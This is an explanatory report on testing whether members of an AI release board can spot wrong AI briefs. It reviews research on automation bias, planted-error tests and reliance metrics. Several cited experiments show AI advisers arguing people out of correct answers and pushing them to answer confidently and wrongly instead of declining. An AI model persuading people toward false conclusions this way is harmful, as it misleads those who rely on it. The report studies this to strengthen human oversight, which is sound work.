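Qazi and colleagues had no group without ChatGPT, so they can't say whether 73.3% is worse than the physicians would have done alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources, but did not alter the model's advice. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it among the 50 physicians, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the group with conventional resources, which suggests that physicians gained little from good advice. Goh's 74% is not a reliable baseline for Qazi's trial because the two trials drew on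 different physicians, and a gap in scores could reflect that difference rather than the advice.

### Would wrong information from anyone do the same?

Medical diagnosis researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that wrong information from any source would mislead physicians in this way. If they are right, Qazi's result reflects the effect of bad information in general and should not be called automation bias. Testing the objection requires an experiment that varies both the source of the advice and whether it is correct.

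Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran an experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. In each of ten timed rounds, a cadet classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then usually received a recommendation and could change the answer. They attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

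Cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst, with no significant difference between the two. They did so nearly twice as often when they read in the survey that the adviser had been extensively tested. This supports the objection, at least for short recommendations without reasons, because the cadets responded to the adviser's apparent reliability.

The cadets also followed wrong advice from the AI less often than civilians of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The researchers think military education may explain the difference, but the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

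Two details of the design need changing before a board copies it. When no recommendation came, cadets had no chance to revise their answers, so nobody knows how many would have changed them on a second look. A no-advice group should get that second look too. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds. That figure appears to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so keeping it was not a rejection.

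The objection looks weaker when the adviser can argue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser in short text chats. In the last experiment, the adviser was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5, and in the final chat it always argued against the person's answer. When the adviser's position was false, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 63% of the time and with the human adviser 33% of the time. When it was true, they agreed with GPT-5 78% of the time and with the human 65%.

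The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those chatting with the model guessed correctly. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human ones. Another experiment suggests that a chatbot's arguments add to its influence. A chatbot talked 42% of participants out of a correct answer they had been confident about, while a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" that gave no reasons swayed only 17%.

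Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that the label on wrong advice matters little, but a language model can make a better case for a false claim than an untrained person can. A professional analyst with a day to write might do as well as the model. Three groups are enough if the board only wants to know whether its members would resist a bad brief. To decide whether to return to briefs written by staff, it needs a fourth group, whose wrong brief comes from a staff member.

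### Declining to decide

Unlike a physician, who must usually name a diagnosis, a board can postpone a release until it has better evidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI advice affects the decision to withhold judgment. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the language model would almost always be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

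In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined, first without AI and then with it.

| Experiment | People | How the AI's answer arrived | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% → 6% | – |
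| 1b | 310 | Stored wrong answer, on request | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | Stored, on request; participants also rated their confidence | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | Stored, on request; reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Stored, shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

Across the last three experiments, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Some of those with AI must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Participants with AI were also far more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence on a 100-point scale was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

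In the fourth experiment, participants with money at stake could have avoided any loss by declining every question. Those who also had AI got 14% of the questions right, declined 7% and got 79% wrong, losing an average of 6.5 cents per question. Those without AI lost an average of less than a cent per question.

Answering film trivia with only 10 cents at stake is very different from making a release decision. The advice was also nearly always wrong, so the experiments can't show how often people would decline if the AI were usually right. A good brief should make a board less likely to postpone, because it supplies evidence members would otherwise lack. It would be worrying if a wrong brief reduced postponement as much as a sound one.

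To test for this effect, the designers should add a fourth choice to the board's case, which is to postpone until staff provide a specific piece of evidence that the member must name. Having to name the evidence prevents members from postponing just to avoid deciding. The panel should mark this option as defensible or not, like any other.

### What kind of wrong, and how wrong

In most of these experiments, the advice was a wrong answer to a question with one right answer. Strategic advice can fail in other ways, sometimes even when every sentence is true. The table shows four ways to change the board's accurate brief so that it recommends four hours for everyone. The designers can use these if the panel rejects that option. Each version differs from the accurate brief only in the flaw and whatever follows from it.

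| Flaw | What the wrong brief tells members | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Monitoring caught 86% of unwanted actions in longer tasks | Test results showing 66 caught out of 100 |
| Omitted option | The choice is between one hour and four hours for everyone | A staff memo proposing the three-month trial |
| Wrong causal claim | Monitoring missed actions in longer tasks because its logs filled up, and an update has fixed this | A record showing that staff installed the update before the tests |
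| Misplaced goal | Four hours is best because customers will finish the most work | The board's policy, which puts catching unwanted actions ahead of convenience |

A false fact is the easiest flaw to score, but a member can catch it by comparing two numbers, without understanding why the limit exists. A member can't find an omitted option by checking the brief line by line, and has to ask what else the board could do. The wrong causal claim is probably the best test of strategic understanding, because a member who sees that the update came before the tests can predict that monitoring will keep missing actions in long tasks. A misplaced goal is the hardest to score fairly. Members may sincerely disagree about how much customers' convenience should count, so the file needs a written policy to judge the brief against.

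A member who catches one kind of flaw may not catch the others, so the designers should put only one kind in each case and report the results for each kind separately. Schoenegger and colleagues came closest to testing a flaw in reasoning with their overconfident assistant, which still improved people's forecasts.

The flaw must be serious enough to change the decision. If the brief gave the catch rate for longer tasks as 68% when it was 66%, a member could miss the error and still vote correctly. Qazi and colleagues inserted errors that NEJM Clinician describes as clinically significant. For the board, the equivalent is a flaw that leads to an option the panel rejects.

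Members must also be able to find the flaw using the file. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants mostly had no way to check the AI's answer, which suits a study of deference but would be unfair in a test of understanding. The pilot can show whether the difficulty is right. The flaw is too obvious if all three monitoring engineers reject the wrong brief at a glance, and too well hidden if none rejects it after reading the whole file.

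Difficulty also depends on what members already know. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the chatbot persuaded 84% of participants on the questions they had been least sure about, while 42% gave up a correct answer they had been confident in. A member who has spent ten years on monitoring may notice a false catch rate but miss an equally serious error about contract law, so the cases should put flaws in different parts of the brief.

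Deliberately wrong briefs should be used only in rehearsals, because live decisions need different rules. The designers should mark every page as rehearsal material so nobody later quotes a false figure as real. They should tell members beforehand that some briefs may contain deliberate errors, without saying which, and explain every error after the last case.

### Suspicion or understanding

A member who rejects every brief will get every wrong-advice case right. Jones and colleagues' third experiment shows how easily people can learn to do this. For four rounds, a chatbot gave advice that was either always right or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure of. Among participants who learned the correct answer after every round, the chatbot with the good record persuaded 67% and the one with the bad record persuaded 21%. Among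 those who got no feedback, the chatbot with the good record persuaded 38% and the one with the bad record 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

With feedback, a one-line hint persuaded 25% of participants when the adviser had a good record and 6% when it had a bad one. A bare hint contains no reasoning to evaluate, so these participants had learned only that the source was unreliable. The same pattern among participants who were given arguments therefore does not show that feedback made them better judges of arguments. Similarly, a board that hears after each rehearsal that the brief was wrong may simply learn to distrust rehearsal briefs. In a test, as opposed to training, members should not get the results until everyone has finished every case.

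Too many wrong briefs can also make members warier than they would be at work, where most briefs are sound. A mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, built up trust first. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Nine board members can't work through 50 cases, but they have already used the AI for real decisions, and the designers can preserve their trust by starting with a sound brief.

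In 2026, Qazi and colleagues ran a second trial, with 72 physicians, to test whether warnings reduce over-reliance. A warning can improve scores when the advice is wrong just by making people suspicious of all advice, so tests of warnings also need cases where the advice is sound. Prompting people to question an AI does not always help either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI's plan. Participants whose prompt concerned the AI's assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving an accurate response.

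Cases with sound advice reveal suspicion only if rejecting the advice is a mistake. The accurate brief in the board's case recommends a trial. If the panel also considers it defensible to keep the one-hour limit, a member who distrusts all briefs can vote to keep it without making a mistake. The designers therefore need some cases in which caution is a mistake. For example, attackers might already be exploiting a flaw in the model that customers use, while a corrected model has passed every test and is waiting to be released. A sound brief would recommend releasing the corrected model, and a wrong one would recommend waiting.

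Combining the two kinds of brief with the two kinds of recommendation gives four cases. The table shows how three members would do if they ignored the evidence.

| Brief | Follows every brief | Rejects every brief | Always chooses caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, recommends release | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sound, recommends waiting | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong, recommends release | Wrong | Right | Right |
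| Wrong, recommends waiting | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each of them gets two out of four. A member has to use the evidence in the file to do reliably better. If the designers had used only wrong briefs that recommended release, as many would by instinct, the suspicious member and the cautious one would both have scored perfectly.

Adding two cases without a brief, one where release is right and one where waiting is right, gives each member six cases. That is a lot of rehearsal, and the scores will still be rough. A member who tossed a coin between releasing and waiting would get all four cases in the table right one time in sixteen. If all nine members did so, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 44%. Even a member who votes correctly by reading the evidence may have reacted to something other than the flaw, and the testers can't tell from the vote whether that member could say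 where the brief went wrong.

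## Testing whether people find errors planted in AI briefs

In a planted-error test, a member has to find the flaw in a brief and explain what is wrong. The brief's recommendation can be sound despite the flaw, so a member may vote correctly and still fail the test.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have tested security staff this way for at least twenty years. Their method, threat image projection, inserts a prerecorded X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious. If the threat was false, the system reveals this at once, and the screener examines the bag's image again with the false threat removed. If the system inserted nothing, staff inspect the bag further. The system also records each false threat that a screener misses.

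Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed four years of these records from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 false threats and 728 screeners. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. About 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, where 0 means scores are pure chance and 1 means they contain no random error. That is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual.

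The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last. By then the average screener was finding about nine in ten false threats, so people's scores were too similar to rank them well. Screeners may have become better at the job or begun to recognise images they had seen before. If a board's designers reused errors, they too would be unsure whether members had improved or were recognising old errors. A board would also have far fewer than 100 results per member, so its scores would be much rougher.

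The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, a screener who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above average on false threats had about 1.5 times the average screener's odds of catching the real item. Buser and colleagues report that earlier researchers had found a moderate correlation between false-threat scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the false ones, so the scores are better for comparing people than for estimating how much they would catch at work. No test of planted errors in documents has comparable evidence of validity.

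Some false threats look false, for example when a projected bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search bags from 600 threat-projection images, with and without the false threat. About one image in six contained a badly aligned threat. Screeners found these more easily, but Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that this raised the airport's overall hit rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out the simplest bags had a larger effect, lowering the hit rate by about ten points. The equivalent of a simple bag in a brief is a short paragraph containing a single number, and errors placed there will make readers look more careful than they are.

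People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Real bombs are far rarer than that, and airports use fake ones partly to keep screeners expecting them. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports that rarity also reduces false alarms. Part of the effect is therefore that people want more evidence before they report a target. A board member who knows that a rehearsal brief may contain errors will probably find more of them than on an ordinary working day.

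### Errors in documents

Reading a brief takes an hour and requires reasoning, whereas a screener searches an image in seconds. The best-known results for documents come from medical journals and are old. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine in the first paper, and training helped only slightly. Ten years earlier, Fiona Godlee and colleagues found that *BMJ* reviewers commented on an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses. These reviewers were judging whether a paper deserved publication, and some may have stopped once they had enough reasons to reject it. Board members who know they are looking for errors should do better, but designers should expect low scores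 even from competent readers.

Barrett and colleagues propose two tests, which nobody has taken yet, of whether people making AI safety decisions can challenge a case. In the first, an expert plants one error in the safety case. In the second, an expert plants two or three substantial errors in a plausible analysis of the system and its surroundings, without revealing how many. To pass the second test, the decision-maker must find and explain every error, though well-argued false alarms are acceptable.

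Hiding the number of errors is sensible, because a reader who knows there are three will relax after finding the third. The pass mark is less sensible, because it makes passing depend heavily on how many errors the expert plants. A member with an 80% chance of finding any one error would find both of two errors 64% of the time, but all of three only 51% of the time. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring each error separately. They also need some limit on false alarms, since a member could otherwise catch every error by disputing every paragraph.

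Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran a planted-error test in their experiment on prompts for questioning AI plans. They asked 214 people to review an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Two of the plans were sound, one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one contained irrelevant steps. In the three faulty cases, the AI's draft followed the faulty plan. Participants wrote feedback in their own words, and the researchers compared it with the list of planted errors. Feedback counted as accurate if it identified the planted error or, for a sound plan, reported no error. A board should use the same open format, because members who have to write out the problem can't score by guessing from a list.

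Participants gave less accurate feedback on the flawed plans than on the sound ones. The effect of the prompts is less clear. In the raw figures, people whose prompt concerned the AI's assumptions were the most accurate of the four groups, but after statistical adjustment they were the least accurate. The adjustment reversed the order of all four groups, as well as the difference between flawed and sound plans. Entering accurate responses as inaccurate ones would produce this pattern, although Ghosh and colleagues report no such mistake and describe the two orders as consistent. Until someone explains the reversal, the experiment is useful for its design but not as evidence for or against the prompts.

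### Writing an error and checking it

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, developed a careful procedure for planting flaws. They wanted to test whether AI models could judge machine-learning research, so they had models rewrite published experiments as short proposals and then make a copy of each with one flaw in its method. A typical proposal ran to about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changed 2% of the text. Other checks, also run by models, confirmed that:

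- the edited detail departed from the original paper;
- the edit changed what a researcher would actually do;
- a reader could detect the flaw from the text provided;
- no odd wording gave the flaw away.

People with graduate training in the field then reviewed 210 of the pairs. They chose the sounder proposal without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 of the flaws (79%). The sample overrepresented difficult pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole collection is valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the experiment but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse.

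By that estimate, about one in seven flaws that had passed every automatic check was not clearly a flaw. Reviewers accepted only 66% of the flaws in the hardest pairs, where none of the three strongest models had chosen correctly, compared with 93% in pairs where at least two had. If nobody in a board's pilot finds a planted error, the designers should check that it is an error before they call it difficult. The reviewers' own success rate doesn't show how many flaws people find unaided, because the reviewers knew that one proposal in each pair was flawed and saw the differences highlighted.

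The rest of the brief needs checking too, since real documents contain errors that nobody planted. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. A board member who spots an unplanted mistake has read carefully, but would lose marks under an answer key that lists only the planted ones. The designers should run several AI checkers over the accurate brief, correct the mistakes they find, and then have a person judge every objection that members raise.

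They should also vary how obvious the errors are, so that most people don't score too well to be told apart, as happened at the airport. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 subtle, clear and blatant errors in 30 scientific papers. A numerical error could be a small change in a decimal, a pair of swapped digits, or a set of percentages adding up to more than 100. They also kept a clean copy of every paper to see what reviewers would object to when there were no planted errors.

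The board's accurate brief recommends a three-month trial of four-hour tasks. The table shows three errors that the designers could plant without changing that recommendation.

| Kind of error | What the brief contains | What a member should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | "Only 34 of the 500 unwanted actions came in tasks longer than an hour." | The right number is 100, and 34 is how many of those monitoring missed |
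| Faulty inference | "Monitoring caught 90% of unwanted actions, so it would miss about one in ten in four-hour tasks." | The 90% comes mostly from short tasks, and in longer ones monitoring missed about one in three |
| Omission | The 90% figure, without the separate results for short and long tasks | Nobody can judge a four-hour limit without the results for long tasks |

The faulty inference is a better test of strategic understanding than the wrong figure, because it starts from a true number, and to catch it the member has to know what that number measures. If the designers want two or three errors of the same kind in one brief, they should put them in unrelated sections, so that finding one doesn't expose another.

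Pointing to the right sentence should earn only part of the credit. A member who flags the faulty inference because "the number looks high" hasn't shown that they understand the evidence. The testers can give one mark for finding the error, one for explaining it, and one for saying how the correction affects the decision. Here, the correction weakens the case for four hours and makes the trial's hourly checks more important.

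### Scoring hits and false alarms

Counting only the errors that a member finds would reward members who flag everything. The airport scores have this weakness because Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms. The system kept only total counts of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for breaches such as oversized bottles of liquid.

The designers can number the main claims in a brief and ask members to mark each one as sound or flawed. The hit rate is the share of flawed claims that a member marks as flawed. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that the member marks as flawed. Suppose two members, Ada and Ben, each judge 15 claims over several rehearsals, and five of the claims are flawed. Ada marks three of the five flawed claims and one of the ten sound ones as flawed, so her hit rate is 0.6 and her false-alarm rate is 0.1. Ben marks four flawed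 claims and four sound ones as flawed, so his rates are 0.8 and 0.4.

Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two rates. It assumes that every claim looks wrong to the reader to some degree, that flawed claims look more wrong on average, and that the two groups overlap. The reader marks any claim that looks wrong enough to pass some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises hits and false alarms together, so neither rate alone shows how well the reader can tell the groups apart. The usual measure of that ability is d-prime:

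*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.6 becomes 0.25 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. Ada's d-prime is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. Ben's is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. Guessing gives a d-prime of 0 on average. Ben catches more errors than Ada but, by this measure, is worse at telling flawed claims from sound ones.

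That conclusion depends on an assumption which fails for baggage. D-prime treats flawed and sound items as equally varied, but some knives are much harder to see than others. Sterchi and colleagues told 31 screeners to be readier to call a bag suspicious, and their d-prime fell, although nothing had happened to their skill. Another measure, *dₐ*, allows for the extra variety among targets:

*dₐ* = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(hit rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)]

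Here *s* is the spread of the sound items divided by the spread of the flawed ones. With *s* at 0.6, the measure stayed steady when the screeners changed their threshold. A second experiment, with 124 security officers, gave an *s* of 0.5. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting *dₐ* with that value alongside d-prime. The choice between the two measures changes which board member scores higher.

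| Member | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *dₐ* with *s* = 0.6 | *dₐ* with *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

Nobody has measured *s* for errors in briefs. Planted errors differ in difficulty, so the true value may well be below 1. The scores show that Ben objects more readily than Ada, but not which of them judges better. A single extra catch by Ada would raise her d-prime by more than the gap between them. If members rate their confidence in each mark, the testers can calculate hits and false alarms at several thresholds and estimate *s* from the board's pooled answers. They also need a correction for perfect scores, because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of marked claims and 1 to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.

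Better discrimination does not always make someone more useful to the board. If a year's briefs contained 200 claims, 10 of them wrong, then at the same rates Ada would flag 25 claims, including 6 of the errors, and Ben would flag 84, including 8. If staff need ten minutes to check each flag, checking Ben's would take about ten more hours a year and catch two more errors. The extra time is worthwhile if either of those errors could lead to a dangerous release, but not if both are trivial.

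### What AI reviewers find, and what they miss

AI systems can now do much of this work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to nine configurations of general AI models and two commercial review tools. Litvak discarded an initial set because the models found them too easily. The best model found 71 of the final 100, at about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

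Those figures leave out false alarms. The best model made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the others were right. Zubeldia and colleagues did check, and they report false-positive rates below 10% for most of their systems. The best performers found 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. A board should therefore have several AI systems review each brief before its members read it. The board still needs the test, because errors caught by AI reviewers don't show whether the members understand the decision. But finding wrong figures is no longer a good use of the members' time, so the test should concentrate on errors that people can find only if they understand the case.

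The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Readers need that statement to rule out selective reporting. Seven cases from one field is a small sample, but omissions are the kind of flaw most likely to survive an AI review and reach the board.

Omissions need a separate test, because members can't mark a sentence that isn't there. After reading the brief, and before opening the file, each member could name up to three facts they would need before voting. The limit stops anyone from scoring by asking for everything. For the omission in the table, a member would score a hit by asking how well monitoring worked on tasks longer than an hour. Other members would get the complete brief, which includes those results, so asking for them would count as a false alarm. The groups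 would swap on the next case.

The designers can use AI reviewers to choose which omissions to plant. They would write a dozen, have the reviewers check each version of the brief, and keep the omissions that the reviewers miss but the monitoring engineers in the pilot notice.

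## Measuring whether people follow the AI when they should

A member can find every planted error in a brief and still follow a bad recommendation. Measures of reliance track what members do with the advice. The simplest is the share of final judgements that match the AI's, but it can be badly misleading.

In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed four earlier studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 diagnostic decisions. The clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's 79% of the time, but they had changed their minds in only 8% of cases, so most of the agreement existed before they saw any advice.

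In one of the studies, radiologists checked MRI scans of knees for damage. They were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 67% of scans even if the radiologists never saw the AI's answers. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time, and they had changed 6% of their diagnoses. Orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures in X-rays had almost the same agreement rate, 72%, but had changed 24% of their diagnoses. That study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so its figures are rough. Answers can also be wrong when clinicians and the AI agree, as 27% of such diagnoses were in a study of heart traces.

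### The three-step record

To tell whether the AI influenced a member's answer or just happened to match it, testers need to record the member's first judgement, the AI's advice and the member's final judgement on each question. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance published since 2018. In 20 of them, people decided, saw the advice and then decided again.

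Board members could use the file to answer yes-or-no questions before opening the brief. One question might be whether the overall catch rate would fall below 85% if half of the unwanted actions came in long tasks. The testers would lock each answer, show the member the AI's answer, and ask again. Some of the AI's answers must be wrong, as in the trials with deliberately wrong advice. Asking each of nine members ten questions over several rehearsals would give 90 records.

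Recording a first judgement may change behaviour, because people tend to defend an answer they have written down. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it straight away. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and think this conclusion should be re-examined, because the best achievable scores differed between the groups. Testers should also let members reconsider their answers to a few extra questions without any advice, to count the answers they would change anyway.

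### Two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use only the records in which the first judgement and the advice differ. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is then right. They calculate two ratios:

- *Relative self-reliance* = correct first judgements kept against wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements that met wrong advice
- *Relative AI reliance* = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first judgements that met right advice

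Suppose the board's 90 records look like this:

| First judgement | AI's advice | Records | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 7 kept, 5 abandoned |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 corrected, 5 kept |
| Right | Right | 50 | All unchanged |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | All unchanged |

Relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, and relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The five abandoned judgements are cases of over-reliance, and the five uncorrected ones are cases of under-reliance. The other 58 records can't be used to measure reliance, because a member who agreed with the AI from the start would give the same final answer whether they trusted it or ignored it.

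Neither ratio means much alone. A member who always follows the AI scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and a member who never follows it scores the reverse. The two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone who follows the AI at a fixed rate regardless of who is right. Someone who follows it in 60% of disagreements, for example, will score about 0.6 and 0.4. The board's ratios add up to 1.33, so its members had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

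The same sum changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. By design, the AI was right on half of the reviews. Participants who saw only the AI's answer kept 72% of their correct judgements when the AI was wrong and corrected 30% of their wrong judgements when it was right. These ratios add up to 1.01, which is about what people would score if they kept their first answer seven times in ten whatever the AI advised. The 72% is therefore weak evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted it. For participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI, the ratios were 69% and 39%, which add up to 1.08, so these participants may have had a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

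The board's ratios describe the whole board, not any one member. Members judged correctly and then received wrong advice only twelve times, little more than once each, and keeping one more of those judgements would have raised the share kept from 0.58 to 0.67. Campagner and colleagues criticise the ratios for using only part of the data and prefer measures that divide by every record. For the board, that would add the other 58 records, but members didn't have to choose between their own answer and the AI's in any of those.

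Confidence ratings can provide some information about those 58. Campagner and colleagues treat agreement as appropriate reliance if a person becomes more confident when both are right, or less confident when both are wrong. This gives too much credit to a board, whose members read the same file as the AI. Nour ITS (2026), in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*, reports that MIT researchers found people mistaking repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. A member whose reading of the file matches the AI's should become only slightly more confident, but if both are right, the measure counts any increase as appropriate, however large.

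### Disagreement over what counts as over-reliance

Researchers have not settled on these ratios. In Raees and Papangelis's review, ten studies used them and ten used an older definition, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. The other two recorded whether the first judgement, the advice and the final judgement were each right or wrong, and used the eight possible combinations to see where the AI had helped or done harm. The choice of definition greatly changes the board's results.

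| | Older definition | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 13 of 20 (65%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Under-reliance | 5 of 70 (7%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

The older definition attributes to the AI eight mistakes that members had already made on their own. It also makes under-reliance look rare, because it divides by all the cases where the AI was right, including the 50 where the member already agreed. A published rate of over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state what they divided by.

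The studies also provide little evidence about people like board members. Twenty of the 22 used novices, and about a third simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have concentrated on over-reliance and somewhat neglected under-reliance. Yet in Campagner and colleagues' data, clinicians were more likely to reject correct advice that would have fixed a mistake than to accept it, and much more likely to resist wrong advice than to be misled by it. The radiologists were especially reluctant to change their answers. Experienced board members might behave the same way, and a test that measured only over-reliance would then miss their main weakness, which is rejecting correct advice.

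### How often people follow, and how well they choose

Guo and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that the usual definitions mix up knowing how often the AI is right with telling when it is right. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten, and nothing in the file shows that it is wrong in this case. A member who follows it acts sensibly, but if the AI turns out to be wrong, the usual definitions record over-reliance. They also treat a mistake in a near toss-up the same as a mistake in an obvious case.

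Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person ends up with the AI's answer. They compare that person with an ideal chooser, who sees the evidence and both answers and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

1. **Baseline.** Always following the AI would give 70 right answers out of 90, and always keeping the first judgement would give 62. The baseline is the better of the two, 70.
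2. **Benchmark.** If the file always shows who is right, an ideal chooser gets all 32 disagreements right, plus the 50 questions that both had right, for a total of 82. The other eight are out of reach because both answers were wrong.
3. **Room for improvement.** Combining the members' judgement with the AI's can therefore add at most 12 right answers to the baseline.
4. **Benchmark at the board's own reliance.** Members followed the AI in 20 of the 32 disagreements, or 62.5%. The AI was right in exactly 20 of them, so an ideal chooser who followed it equally often would still score 82.
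5. **Actual score.** The board got 50 + 7 + 15 = 72.

The loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, is (82 − 82) ÷ 12 = 0. The loss from following it in the wrong cases, or discrimination loss, is (82 − 72) ÷ 12 = 0.83. By the ratios, the board over-relied five times and under-relied five times, but by Guo and colleagues' definition it did neither, because it followed the AI as often as it should have, though often in the wrong cases. Members need to get better at seeing which advice is wrong, and telling them to trust the AI less, or to trust it more, would not help.

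Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate if people using the AI do better than either the people or the AI would alone. The board narrowly meets this standard, with 72 right answers when using the AI, compared with 70 and 62 for the two separately. However, it gained only two of the 12 additional right answers available.

The two losses have to be read together. If members had accepted the AI's answer every time, they would have scored 70, with a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0. That discrimination loss would not show good judgment, because they would never have chosen when to follow the AI.

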